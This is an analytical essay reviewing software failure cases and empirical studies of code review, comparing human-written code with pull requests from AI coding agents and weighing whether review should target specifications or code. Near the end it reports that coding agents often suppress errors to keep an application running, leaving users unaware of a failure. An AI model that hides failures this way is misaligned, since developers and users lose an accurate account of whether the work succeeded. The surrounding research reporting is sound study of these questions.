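The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up in June 1996, less than a minute after launch. Its guidance unit ran software from Ariane 4, including an alignment function that was not needed after lift-off. The new rocket flew a different path, and a value grew too large for the space reserved for it. The unit had no handler for this error, so it shut down, and the main computer read the unit's diagnostic message as flight data. The computer then swung the engine nozzles to their limit, and the rocket veered off course (Easterbrook, 2005).

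Someone who classifies errors by their repair can call the Ariane 5 failure an implementation error, because a few lines of code to handle the overflow would have kept the unit running. But the developers left those lines out on purpose to keep the processor's load below 80%, and analysis for Ariane 4 had shown that a value large enough to overflow was physically impossible. The code was adequate for Ariane 4. Someone who classifies errors by their origin would therefore place this one in the specification, which nobody had revised to include Ariane 5's flight path.

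There is also a case for reviewing the architecture. The designers assumed that a unit would fail only because of a random hardware fault, so they designed it to shut down and hand over to a backup. But the backup ran the same software and failed in the same way.

A careful reader of the code might have questioned the missing handler, but could not have seen why its absence had become dangerous. *Software Assumptions Failure Tolerance* (2016) points out that the Ariane 4 code had no mechanism to store or check the assumption about its physical environment. An hour spent asking which facts about Ariane 4 were no longer true for Ariane 5 would probably have been more useful than an hour spent reading the code.

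#### Apple's "goto fail"

In February 2014 Apple fixed a security flaw in the code that iPhones and Macs used to confirm a website's identity. The code ran a series of checks, each followed by the instruction "goto fail", which jumps to the end of the function if the check fails. In one place the instruction was repeated by mistake, and the second copy ran even when the check above it had passed. The program then skipped the remaining steps, including the server signature check, and reported success. An attacker who controlled the network connection could pose as a trusted site.

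Here the mistake originated in the same line where it was located. The standard for secure connections required the signature check, and the functions around the mistake had sensible responsibilities. The lack of a forged signature in Apple's test plan would explain why nobody caught the mistake, but not how it began. If every missing test counted as a specification error, hardly any line errors would be left. Of the three cases, this one most clearly favours reviewing the code, although a warning about unreachable code could also have caught the mistake in seconds.

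#### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a file of detection rules that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The rules could refer to 21 input values, but the program on the customers' computers supplied only 20. Earlier files accepted anything for the twenty-first value, so the program did not read it. The July file required a specific match, so the program read past the end of its list. Because the program ran inside the core of Windows, this error crashed the whole computer.

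CrowdStrike could fix the implementation by adding a check on the length of the list. However, the mismatch between 21 and 20 values is an interface error that the company had introduced months earlier. Its program for validating new rule files was built on the same assumption that 21 values would be available, so it approved this file. A staged rollout would have limited the damage whatever the cause, but CrowdStrike sent the file to customers without one.

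A study of code changes could miss this failure because the July file was configuration, not program code. Its rules looked valid to anyone who believed the twenty-first value existed. To find the error, a reviewer would have had to compare the definition of the rules with the program that supplied the values.

In accident research, the missing handler and the short list count as technical causes. Leveson, who studies accidents at MIT, distinguishes these from systemic factors, which include the reasons people made the errors. Two investigators can agree on every technical fact about Ariane 5 and still assign the failure to different levels, because one traced the causes a step further back than the other.

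### What never enters the records

Failure records also give a poor count of the errors people make, because they contain only those that earlier checks missed. In the formula, a review removes n × (1 − a) × d errors and leaves n × (1 − a) × (1 − d). Suppose developers make 40 errors in a specification and 40 in the code, and automatic checks catch none of them. If reviewers find 36 of the specification errors and 20 of the code errors, later records will contain 4 specification errors and 20 code errors, even though the specification review removed more errors than the code review.

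AT&T's tracking system began with testing, and Perry and Stieg note that developers resolved problems from the architecture, design and coding phases informally, without recording them. Lutz also began with errors from late testing. A high count of requirements errors in such a sample may mean that people make many of them, or only that early reviews are bad at finding them. If early reviews miss these errors because reviewers struggle to see what a document leaves out, another hour with the same document may not help much.

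Researchers often have no measure of harm either. Perry and Stieg used days of repair work, which would rank the shop's one-character comparison error near the bottom. The NASA mission's records don't include a severity rating for every failure. Goseva-Popstojanova and Hamill report that the rating was missing for 13% of failures in orbit, even though engineers documented those more carefully. *Recording problems (incident count metrics)*, a guide from Queen Mary University of London, warns that faults alone usually reveal little about a system's reliability, because what matters to users is how often the system misbehaves in operation.

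The location of a repair is also an unreliable guide to where the failure originated. In the NASA data, 18% of the failures that engineers fixed only in the code had begun as requirements or design faults. Engineers also resolved about 6% of the failures from coding faults by changing only the requirements, mostly to make the document match code that already worked. Fixing 15% of all failures required changes in both the component that had failed and at least one other. These figures depend on careful manual sorting by Hamill and Goseva-Popstojanova, who worked with the mission's staff to group 105 different entries in the field describing engineers' changes into six categories.

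Collections of famous disasters have a different bias. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) presents failures used in teaching and explains how they were chosen. It favors recent cases with a documented cost and a root cause that students can discuss. Those are good reasons to teach Ariane 5, but they mean that an outage with several interacting causes and no published report will rarely be included, however much it cost.

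There is also no reason to expect the causes of defects to occur in the same proportions when coding agents write the software. Of the design and coding defects at AT&T, developers attributed 17.8% to not knowing something they needed to know, and 6.8% to submitting, under pressure, work they knew was wrong. Many of the interface errors on Voyager and Galileo arose because two teams had not talked to each other. An agent that writes both of the shop's services has no second team to misunderstand, but it can still finish the order service without checking which unit the payment service expects.

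## Studies of reviewers reading code changes

Failure records contain the mistakes that reviewers and testers missed. Other researchers have observed reviews, classified reviewers' comments, and tracked reviewed files through later releases. Their work helps to estimate the share of errors a person finds and the time it takes, which are two quantities in the formula for harm prevented per hour. People wrote nearly all the code in these studies, so the results are a better guide to the limits of human readers than to the mistakes in agents' code.

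### Formal inspections of designs and code

*Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes a formal procedure from IBM. A team of about four, including a moderator, the designer, the coder and a tester, inspected the detailed design and later inspected the code in the same way. Each person first studied the material alone. In the meeting, one of them, usually the coder, paraphrased it aloud, covering every branch of the logic at least once, while the others looked for errors. They recorded each error without discussing how to fix it.

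In one IBM project, the two inspections found about two-thirds of all the errors reported during development, before anyone tested the program on a machine. At the insurer Aetna, where two programmers wrote an application of 4,439 statements, inspectors found 38 errors per thousand statements and unit tests found another 8. Acceptance testing and six months of use revealed no more, so Fagan calculated that the inspections had found 82% of the errors. About half of the errors the inspectors found were logic errors, mostly omissions.

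Both percentages combine design and code inspections, so they do not show what people achieve by reading code alone. Fagan estimated each inspection's savings separately for one part of an operating system. Per thousand lines, the design inspection saved 94 hours of programmers' time and the code inspection saved 51, while a third inspection after unit testing took 20 hours more than it saved. This favours reading at the higher level. But each design statement stood for only three to ten instructions, so the design was much closer to code than to a page of rules about refunds. Fagan, who was arguing for the method, also cautioned that IBM's results might not hold everywhere.

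The inspections were slow. For operating-system code, Fagan gave a pace of 125 lines an hour in preparation and 150 in the meeting. Aetna's inspectors covered 709 and 539. At Aetna's pace, four people would spend a total of about 65 hours on the shop's 5,000-line refund change, or nearly 300 at the operating-system pace. The refund calculation assumed one reader spending 12.5 hours, so a team that wanted Fagan's yields would get a much lower return per hour from reading every line.

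Later researchers doubted that the meeting was worth holding. Fagan had written that people found far fewer errors while preparing than in the meeting. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Votta that found the opposite, and another by Johnson and Tjahjono that found no significant difference in detection between reviews with and without a meeting. Open-source projects, whose contributors could not easily meet, reviewed changes by email. From the mid-2000s, tools such as GitHub and Google's Mondrian let reviewers comment on the changed lines in a web page.

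This lighter review is also easier to skip. In *Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects*, Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues (2014) examined more than 30 mature projects that claimed to review every change and found that only two did.

### What reviewers find in a diff

Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009), in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, studied nine reviews at a company that makes engineering software and 23 reviews by students. They defined a defect as anything the review team agreed was a departure from good quality. They separated functional defects, which could make the program fail when it runs, from maintainability defects, which make code harder to understand or change. About 75% of the findings concerned maintainability. Excluding false alarms, the share was 77% at the company and 85% among the students.

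The percentages that Mäntylä and Lassenius report for the company imply roughly this breakdown:

| Kind of defect | Share at the company | A similar defect in the shop's code |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | 42% | Both services keep their own table of refunds |
| Documentation, including names | 27% | A variable called "amount" does not show whether it holds cents or euros |
| Function | 23% | The comparison that should refuse large refunds is reversed |
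| Layout | 8% | Uneven indentation makes a condition hard to follow |

Beller and colleagues compared the code that authors submitted with the code that reviewers accepted, because reviewers' remarks do not always lead to changes. They classified more than 1,400 changes made during review in ConQAT, a tool for monitoring software quality, and GROMACS, a program that simulates molecules. Between 69% and 81% of the changes concerned maintainability, depending on the sample. Authors and reviewers discarded 7% to 35% of the review comments, and authors made 10% to 22% of the changes without a written request. In two of the three samples, more than half of the tasks passed review unchanged.

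The similar ratio in different projects suggests that it is not specific to one company. Both research teams also counted doubtful cases as functional, so the functional share may be lower than they report. But functional defects were scarce at the company Mäntylä and Lassenius studied partly because programmers had tested their code before the review. The 25% therefore describes the defects left after testing, not how often programmers make functional mistakes.

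The classification also has no category for mistakes in the requirements or design documents. If a reviewer noticed that the shop had forgotten partial refunds, the finding would at best have been counted among the few "larger" functional defects, which include incomplete features. The studies therefore don't measure how often reviewers reading a diff discover that the specification is wrong.

For *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* (2013), Bird and Bacchelli interviewed and surveyed developers and managers at Microsoft and classified hundreds of review comments. Participants gave finding defects as their main reason for reviewing, but the reviews were less about defects than they expected. In *Investigating Code Review Practices in Defective Files* (2015), Thongtanunam, McIntosh and colleagues found that reviewers also focused on maintainability in 11,736 reviews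 from Qt, a toolkit for building applications. This was true even for files that later turned out to have defects, where comments about functionality would have been most useful.

### Small matters or early signs of design errors

The 75% figure could support Jain's view that people should stop reading diffs, if it shows that reviewers spend their time on trifles. Some of the data supports that reading. In the projects Beller and colleagues studied, code comments were the most common thing to change during review, at about 20% of changes, and the names of variables and functions made up another 10%. At the company Mäntylä and Lassenius studied, documentation and layout together accounted for about a third of the real defects. Formatting tools can fix most layout problems without a person.

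But structural defects were the largest group at the company, and some of them were design errors, such as functions in the wrong part of the program, missing classes, and solutions that the programmer needed to rethink altogether. Mäntylä and Lassenius point out that someone could have found some of these errors in a design diagram. The company reviewed its designs before coding, but its developers still found design-level problems in the code. Either the design review had missed these problems or they arose during coding, when developers make many small design decisions that no document records.

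The shop's mistakes show how a maintainability remark can prevent a failure. A reviewer who asks why there are two refund tables is asking about structure, because both tables work on the day of the review. Without that question, the tables will later hold conflicting records of rejected refunds. A request to rename "amount" to "amount in cents" is a documentation remark, but the new name might lead the author to notice that the payment service takes amounts in euros.

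Poor structure also slows later work on a program, even when nothing fails. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite two experiments that compared programs with the same functions but different structure. In one, adding functions to the less maintainable version took 28% longer and fixing errors took 36% longer. In the other, implementing changes to requirements took 36% longer and fixing errors took 28% longer. These delays don't arise if nobody modifies the program again, so the value of reviewers' remarks about structure depends on how long the software will last.

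Still, not all structural findings were about architecture. Many concerned duplicated code, unused functions or awkward statements inside one part. No one checked which findings would have caused a failure, and Mäntylä and Lassenius knew of no research linking a defect's technical type to its severity, which the formula needs. Because the 75% is a share of findings, most of the prevented harm could still have come from the other 25%.

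The figure is also weak evidence for moving human review from code to documents. Mäntylä and Lassenius mention an industrial study of document inspections in which only 17% of the faults found would have carried over into the code. Document reviewers evidently spend time on small matters too. The findings best support a narrower change, in which tools check layout and routine naming rules and people still review structure.

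### Errors that remain after review

*An Industrial Experience Report on Retro-inspection* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives an idea of what ordinary reviewers miss. It analyses seven rounds of what a large information and communications technology company calls retro-inspection. In each round, about 20 experienced engineers examined code from other divisions that colleagues had already reviewed and tested, some of which was already in use.

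Between 2019 and 2021, the inspectors reported 527 major, 1,683 moderate and 1,082 minor defects in about 2.5 million lines. They classed a defect as major if the code did not meet its requirements or could cause a failure or a security problem. They found about one major defect per 4,700 lines, and at that rate a change the size of the shop's refund feature would have about one. The company often chose projects for inspection because they had a history of problems or supported core business functions, so the rate may not apply to its other code.

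Yang and colleagues sorted the same defects by type:

| Type | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches of good coding practice | 1,755 | Duplicate or useless code, missing checks on input values |
| Breaches of coding standards | 958 | Style, error handling, logging |
| Security vulnerabilities | 386 | Faulty permissions, exposed information |
| Logic faults | 193 | Wrong business rules, inefficient or incorrect implementations |

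Logic faults and security vulnerabilities together make up only 18% of the total, similar to the functional share in ordinary reviews. The types don't correspond neatly to levels of abstraction. Yang and colleagues write that many logic faults came from poor designs, and the coding standards include rules about design. They also count severity and type separately, so the totals don't show how many of the 527 major defects were logic faults.

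The inspectors gave reasons that explain part of the pattern. One said it was hard to find faults in business logic without knowing a project's background. Others said they looked at important matters such as design when reviewing for their own teams, but concentrated on general issues and style in retro-inspections to avoid arguments with the other division. The number of comments therefore depends on what reviewers are willing to dispute as well as what they notice. The shop could have the same problem if its reviewers find it easier to ask for a better variable name than to tell a colleague that the payment service should own all refund records.

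The inspectors also had too much to read. On average, they were assigned nearly 18,000 lines to read in about two weeks, on top of their normal work. One inspector read a fifth of a 50,000-line assignment, and several others did not finish theirs. In the 2021 round, the most productive inspector reported 112 defects and the least productive reported none. Presumably, more than 3,292 defects had survived review and testing.

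Expertise matters in ordinary reviews as well. Yang and colleagues cite *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs*, a 2015 paper on Microsoft by Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, to support the claim that reviewers with limited expertise and experience are less able to find defects. The title overstates the case, since about a quarter of the problems reviewers found in other studies were functional. Yang and colleagues also cite another Microsoft study, which found that reviewers' share of useful comments rose sharply during their first year and then levelled off. If a company's agents start producing twice as much code, it cannot quickly train enough good reviewers to keep up.

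### How attention runs out

Fagan advised teams to stop after two hours, because they then found fewer errors until they had done something else. The blog Entropic Thoughts cites a stricter estimate from a 2010 book on evidence in software engineering. In the first hour of review in a day, a reviewer finds about one defect every ten minutes, as long as they read fewer than about 50 lines in that time, or at most 300 lines an hour. At one such hour a day, a single reviewer would need more than three working weeks for the shop's 5,000 lines.

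Larger changes are harder for reviewers to attend to fully, even when reviewers respond to them. In the ConQAT project, Beller and colleagues found that developers made more changes during review when a task involved more lines or more files. Each additional file was associated with about 5% more changes, for the same number of altered lines. Who reviewed the code made no measurable difference, which the developers attributed to having worked together for years.

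*Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, September 2026) is the largest study of how reviewers divide their attention between files. It examined 330,343 merged pull requests with more than one file, from 182 projects on GitHub. GitHub lists changed files alphabetically unless the reviewer chooses otherwise. Rahman and colleagues recorded each file's place in the list, the number of comments it received, and whether the next pull request to change the file fixed a bug in it. They identified bug fixes by words such as "fix" and "error" in the developers' descriptions.

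Each additional file in a pull request lowered the odds that a given file would receive any comment by 8.7%. The effect compounds, so ten additional files lower the odds by about 60%. Reviewers probably look at each file less carefully when a pull request is large. A file may also get no comments because a reviewer read it and found nothing to say, but files in large pull requests are unlikely to be so much better than files in small ones that this explains the drop.

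The order of the files mattered much less. In first place, 56.7% of files had a later bug fix, compared with 61.5% in thirtieth place. Files with a later fix had an average position of 8.95, against 8.58 for the others, a difference of less than a twentieth of a standard deviation (Cohen's d = 0.044). Even a difference this small is statistically significant with more than 750,000 records.

The effect was far larger in an earlier experiment with 106 participants, summarised by Rahman and colleagues, in which participants were 64% more likely to detect a bug in the first file than in the last. The experimenters controlled where the bug was, so this is better evidence that position affects detection. Much of the effect may not show up in the project histories, because many reviewers do not follow the alphabetical order and files late in the alphabet may differ from early ones in other ways.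 The measure of bugs is also crude, since it labels more than half of the files as buggy.

The same caution applies to the results on size. In pull requests with two or three files, more than 60% of the files needed a later fix. The share was more than 59% in the largest pull requests, but only 35.1% in those with exactly ten files. Rahman and colleagues suggest that very small changes give reviewers too little context and very large ones give them too much to remember. They do not recommend ten files as a target, and such a sharp dip should be confirmed before anyone relies on it.

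Errors between parts are the hardest to catch when code is presented this way. To notice the shop's confusion of cents and euros, a reviewer must remember one file while reading another, perhaps with a dozen files in between. Developers in an earlier survey by Rahman and colleagues described this difficulty in tracking dependencies across files. A reviewer who started from the message format the two services share could compare both sides directly and would have far less to remember. None of these studies tested that approach.

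### Review effort and defects after release

If reading diffs prevents harm, code that receives more review should have fewer defects after release. Thongtanunam and colleagues found that Qt files that later proved defective had been reviewed less rigorously than clean files. *Four Eyes Are Better Than Two* (Bavota and Russo, 2015) cites research in which components with a high share of reviewed changes needed fewer fixes after release. *A Roadmap for Modern Code Review* (Yang, Gao and colleagues), a survey of 327 papers published between 2013 and 2025, repeats a finding that unreviewed changes are twice as likely to introduce defects as reviewed ones.

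The links between code review and software quality are correlations, and careful teams may both review more and write better code. Krutauz, Dey and colleagues tested the relationship in *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020). They repeated a well-known study of Qt with its original data, then applied the same method to Google's Chrome browser. Their review measures included the length of discussion, the number of rushed reviews and the reviewers' expertise. They also included properties of the code and its history, such as size, earlier defects and the number of people who had worked on it.

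The review measures explained almost no additional variation in defects. For one release of Qt, the full model explained 62% of the variation, and a model without the review measures explained 61%. For the next release, the figures were 66% and 64%. A measure that was important in one release was often unimportant in another. Krutauz and colleagues then used a method that maps how all the measures depend on one another, and found no direct link between review and later defects. Changes without discussion, for example, tended to occur in files that already had many defects, and those files went on to have more.

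Review may still be useful despite this result. Chrome requires review of every change, so the comparison there is mainly between code that received more review and code that received less. Difficult code may attract long discussions and still have more defects afterwards, which would hide a real benefit of review. Rahman and colleagues saw something similar on GitHub, where files that later needed a bug fix had 17% higher odds of receiving a comment during review. Reviewers seem to recognise risky files to some extent but miss some of their defects.

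This result weakens Woodruff's argument that longer reviews and additional comments at firms using coding agents are a sign that reviewers are catching bad changes. The reviewers may be catching them, but in Qt and Chrome the amount of discussion poorly predicted how many defects users would later encounter. Reviewers at the firms using agents could also be writing more comments because the code is harder to follow, or because there are more names and duplicated functions to complain about.

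## Studies of code submitted by AI agents

When an agent works on a public GitHub project, researchers can study its changes, the reviewers' comments and any later repairs. Most of this research draws on AIDev, a collection of pull requests that OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code opened between December 2024 and July 2025. Because the studies share this source, agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies would be. All of the evidence concerns agents from 2025.

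### Why projects reject agents' changes

*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 of these requests, all from projects that more than 100 GitHub users had bookmarked. The projects merged 71.48% of them. The rate varied by agent, from 43% for Copilot to 83% for Codex, and by type of task, from 55% for performance work to 84% for documentation. Rejected requests tended to be larger, and each additional failed automatic check lowered the odds of a merge by about 15%.

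Ehsani and colleagues then sampled 600 rejected pull requests and looked for the main reason each was rejected. Projects had deleted or archived 38 of them, which left 562. In 228 cases, nobody had engaged with the change before it was closed. Another 142 duplicated work in a different pull request, 99 failed automatic checks, and 24 added features the maintainers did not want. Only 19 had an incorrect implementation and 15 an incomplete one.

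*Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) compares 654 rejected pull requests, 109 from each of the five agents and 109 from human developers. Nobody had stated a reason for rejecting 67.9% of them. Reviewers cited poor design for 0.9% of the agents' requests and 5.5% of the people's, the opposite of what one would expect if agents were especially weak at design.

*Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh, 2026) studied only bug fixes, since a project is more likely to reject a fix for a technical reason than over taste. It found no clear reason for 151 of 306 rejections. It labelled one rejection "architecture", but that fix had become irrelevant because the project's architecture had changed.

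The three studies used different categories, so the rows below match only roughly. The counts for Nakashima and colleagues cover the agents' requests alone.

| Main reason for rejection | Ehsani and colleagues | Nakashima and colleagues | Abujadallah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review, inactivity or no stated reason | 228 | 417 | 204 |
| Duplicate, or replaced by other work | 142 | 50 | 18 |
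| Failed automatic checks | 99 | no such category | 21 |
| Unwanted or unimportant change | 24 | 10 | 3 |
| Incorrect, incomplete or breaking code | 34 | 6 | 20 |
| Poor design or wrong approach | no such category | 5 | 8 |
| All requests classified | 562 | 545 | 306 |

Duplicates and unwanted features are mistakes about what the project needs, and in the sample from Ehsani and colleagues they outnumber all the failures in code, 166 to 133. This could support reviewing intent, but these mistakes waste effort more than they cause harm. A maintainer can often close a duplicate after reading its title, and the person who gave the agent the task may have made the mistake.

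The failures in code are no easier to assign to a level. A failed check shows how a mistake was found but not where it began, so the shop's confusion of cents and euros would count as a check failure if an end-to-end test exposed it. Ehsani and colleagues also count code that solves the wrong problem as an incorrect implementation, although the mistake began when its author misunderstood the intent.

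The comparison of designs is fragile because the numbers are small and many requests have no stated reason for rejection. The percentages from Nakashima and colleagues represent 5 of 545 agents' requests and 6 of 109 people's, and they warn that such samples may be too small for strong claims. If reviewers had rejected even 2% of the agents' 376 unexplained requests because of their design, the agents' count would more than double. Requests go unexplained for several reasons. Devin closes its own requests after a week of inactivity, some developers open a request only to try out an agent, and many reviewed requests from agents receive comments only from other agents.

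A rejected change never runs, so it cannot harm users. The better reviewers are at recognising poor designs, the more of them will appear among rejections and the fewer in merged code. Counts of rejections therefore neither confirm nor refute the idea that agents' serious errors concentrate at the upper levels of abstraction.

### Patches that pass the tests

In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 patches written by five AI models. Most of the patches had passed the automatic tests of the SWE-bench benchmark. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, did not tell the maintainers who had written each patch. To measure their consistency, it also included 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years earlier, and the maintainers approved only 68% of these.

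After adjusting for this inconsistency, METR estimates that maintainers would reject about half of the agents' patches that pass the tests. The maintainers complained that some patches broke other code, some did not fix the problem, and some were poorly written, such as wordy code that ignored the project's conventions. Automatic checks therefore miss some errors even in small repairs, and people who know the project can find some of these by reading the code line by line.

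The reasons patches failed differed between models. Maintainers approved hardly more patches from Claude 4 Opus than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of the newer model's patches failed only on quality where the older model's had failed the tests. Claude 4.5 Sonnet then improved mainly on quality. METR does not claim that agents cannot pass review, since each had one attempt and no feedback, and better instructions might solve many of the problems. The maintainers also worked without the projects' usual automatic checks.

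Upper-level errors had little chance to appear in this experiment. Each agent received a written description of a known problem, so it could not choose the wrong feature to build. The human solutions changed about 17 lines on average, which left little room for decisions about which part of a system should handle what. Someone reviewing the shop's 5,000-line refund feature has many such decisions to check.

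Reviewers also comment on function more in agents' code than older studies of human code would suggest. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, cite work by Haider and Zimmermann in which functional correctness was the most common theme of comments on agents' pull requests. In the older studies, about three-quarters of the findings concerned maintainability. Either agents' pull requests contain more functional mistakes, or reviewers look harder for them when an agent wrote the code.

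### Fixes and reverts after merging

Mistakes that survive review can hurt users. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues followed 6,774 merged code changes submitted by agents to popular projects and listed every bug fix within 30 days that touched a file from the original change. They then used a language model to classify whether each fix repaired that change. The model's classifications agreed with a human reader's about as often as two human readers agreed with each other.

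Over the same months, 3.7% of agents' merged pull requests needed a verified fix, compared with 2.3% of people's. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). Half of the fixes arrived in the first week, and 69.6% were opened by the same agent that had made the mistake. *Humans Integrate, Agents Fix* (2026) similarly reports that when agents refer to earlier pull requests by agents, it is mostly to correct them, while people mostly build on them.

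A bug fix to one of the same files followed 22.9% of the agents' merges, but verification confirmed that the fix repaired the merged change in only 4.5% of merges. About four-fifths of the merges that looked faulty by the cruder measure of matching on files alone therefore had no confirmed fault. Several studies that rely on cruder measures find agents no worse than people, or better.

Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, looked for reverts, which undo earlier changes. Within 90 days, 6.1% of Codex's merged requests had one, compared with 14.5% of Devin's and 11.5% of people's. The other three agents' rates were statistically indistinguishable from people's. However, Kraishan counted any commit (a saved set of edits) that touched the request's most-changed file and had a message resembling a revert, so undoing someone else's change to that file would also count.

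*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) compares 2,275 merged requests from agents with 2,275 from people, matched by project and development stage. To identify changes that introduced bugs, it searches for commits with words such as "fix" or "crash" in their messages and traces the repaired lines back to the change that introduced them. Agents' requests contained bug-introducing changes about as often as people's, or slightly less often. But agents may have had easier work, since their most common tasks were documentation, dependency updates and tests.

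The largest comparison is also the most favourable to agents. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) reports that when a person fixed a bug, Claude Code had made the previous change to the file only a third as often as its share of the project's commits would predict. This measure leaves out bugs that agents fix themselves. If agents repair most of their own mistakes, as Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found, the measure will miss most of those mistakes, and a low rate won't show that agents make few.

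Evidence from one company points to no large difference between AI-labelled requests and others. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) examines a firm that had ordered its developers to double their output. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix within a week of an AI-labelled request than after other requests. They were also 4.8 points more likely to open a request for a new feature, so they may just have been busier. The paper calls the result suggestive because the data did not show whether a fix touched the same files as the earlier request.

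These comparisons all sort changes by who wrote them, not by the level of the mistake. They are also likely to miss upper-level mistakes more often than wrong lines. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues count a repair only if it is labeled as a fix, shares a file with the original request and arrives within 30 days. A correction to the shop's reversed comparison would meet all three conditions. The missing support for partial refunds would probably be added later as a new feature, not labeled as a fix. If the agent had changed only the order service, a developer might repair the cents error in the payment service, which shares no file with the original request. The conflicting refund records might go unnoticed for months, past the 30-day limit.

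The company comparison could also miss mistakes that a review of the specification is meant to catch. It treats additional feature requests as a sign of general busyness and subtracts them from the additional fixes, but developers also open feature requests to add forgotten requirements.

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found one sign of trouble that a team can see before merging. Among requests in the same project that touched a similar number of files, one with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of needing a verified fix. Presumably the agent, or the people correcting it, had struggled with those changes. The number of commits could help the shop decide which change to spend the hour of review on, but not whether to spend that hour on the page of rules or on the code.

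### Repeated code and architecture

Some damage builds up even when no single change needs repair. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) reports that agents' code scored 0.29 on a measure of redundancy, against 0.15 for people's, while conventional measures of size and complexity barely differed. Repetition is hard to see in a diff because the existing function the agent should have used is usually in a file the diff doesn't show. Repetition becomes dangerous when someone fixes only one copy. If the shop's agent writes the maximum refund rule twice, correcting the comparison in one place leaves the bug in the other.

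Developers may also remove agents' code sooner than people's. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) compares how soon developers remove the named elements, such as functions, that a request introduces. The median time to removal was 3 days for agents' code and 34 days for people's. Developers could be correcting agents' code quickly, but they could also be using agents for temporary code or in projects that change fast. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a study by Rahman and Shihab with a more mixed result, in which developers changed agents' code less often than people's, but more often to correct it than to adapt it.

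*Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) is the most direct test of architecture. It compared 74 open-source Java projects that had adopted coding agents with 77 similar projects that had not, using the same kind of before-and-after comparison as Chen and Stratton. A program called Arcan counted four structural problems in monthly snapshots of each project: parts that depend on each other in a circle, parts that rely on less stable ones, parts that too many others connect to, and parts that have grown too large.

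In the six months after adoption, the adopters' code grew 12.8% more than that of the other projects, while the number of structural problems rose by a statistically insignificant 1.1%. Problems per thousand lines fell by 6.7%. Larsen and Moghaddam warn against reading this as better architecture, since the ratio fell only because the amount of code grew.

This is the best available evidence against the idea that agents quickly wreck a system's structure. Larsen and Moghaddam cite a contrasting study by He and colleagues of 806 projects that adopted Cursor, in which static analysis warnings rose by 30% and code complexity by 41%. Larsen and Moghaddam suggest, but have not tested, that agents may write tangled code inside each part of a system and still respect the boundaries between parts. If they are right, a reviewer of an established project would find more problems in individual lines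 than in the structure.

The estimate is imprecise, however. Its confidence interval runs from a fall of about 8% in structural problems to a rise of about 11%, which would nearly match the growth in code. The study also omits some of the largest projects because Arcan ran out of memory. Six months is a short time in which to see architecture change. Mature projects also give an agent a structure to follow, whereas in a new project the agent may create the structure itself.

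Arcan also measures only how parts depend on one another, not whether each part has the right responsibilities. The shop's order service and payment service can each keep a refund record without depending on each other, so Arcan would report nothing. Removing the duplicate would even make one service depend on the other. To find this mistake, someone has to know that the shop should have one authoritative record of refunds.

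Agents may make decisions of this kind without anyone noticing. *Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both* (2026) cites Konrad and colleagues, who showed that changing only the wording of a prompt changed the structure of the system produced for the same task. They call this "vibe architecting". This is a reason to review the structure before an agent builds on it, but different structures can work equally well, and the experiment does not establish how often the chosen one causes harm.

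### Sorting the defects in agents' code

Zhang, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools*, classified 3,864 bugs in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, and traced 37.3% to errors in programming interfaces, integration or configuration. These bugs are in the tools themselves, not in the code the tools write. In one, for example, Codex displayed the text of a change instead of applying it to the file. The 37.3% figure is therefore not evidence that agents make most of their mistakes at interfaces.

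*Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) applied static analysis to 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents. Most of the problems the fixes introduced were code smells, which are patterns that make code harder to maintain. Bugs were rarer, but the tool often rated them severe. Differences between agents largely disappeared after adjusting for the size of their changes. The pattern resembles what people find when they review human code.

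*RoadmapBench* (2026) tested agents using newer models on upgrading a program from one version to the next. Of all failures, 39% were implementation errors, 28% were build errors (which stop the program from compiling), 23% were missing parts of the required work, and 6.5% were interfaces that did not match what other code expected. For Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest model tested, only 4% of failures were build errors and 55% were implementation errors.

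As models improve, errors that a compiler catches may become rare, leaving a larger share that someone has to find by testing or reading the code. This favours reviewing the code, but the benchmark's count is biased towards code errors because it gives agents their requirements, which rules out failures caused by a wrong or incomplete specification. It also counts trivial and disastrous failures equally. A reviewer could find many of the missing parts by checking where the code implements each item in the specification, without reading every line.

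AI agents can implement a requirement incorrectly even when the user states it clearly. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, built more than 15 applications with five AI coding tools in November 2025 and sorted hundreds of failures into nine patterns. In one example, a shop wanted to take 10% off any order above $40, but the agent took 10% off each item that cost more than $40. The program ran without errors but charged the wrong prices. A developer would only need to change a few lines to fix it, but a reviewer would have to know the shop's rule to see that those lines were wrong.

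The group also found that agents often suppress errors to keep an application running. In a journal application, a request for an AI summary failed, and the code recorded the error only where a programmer would look, so the user saw "Generating…" indefinitely. This habit could be harmful in more important software, given the catastrophic failures that Yuan and colleagues traced to faulty error handling. DAPLab does not report how often each pattern occurred, and its agents built applications from scratch, which may be harder for them than adding to a well-organised program.

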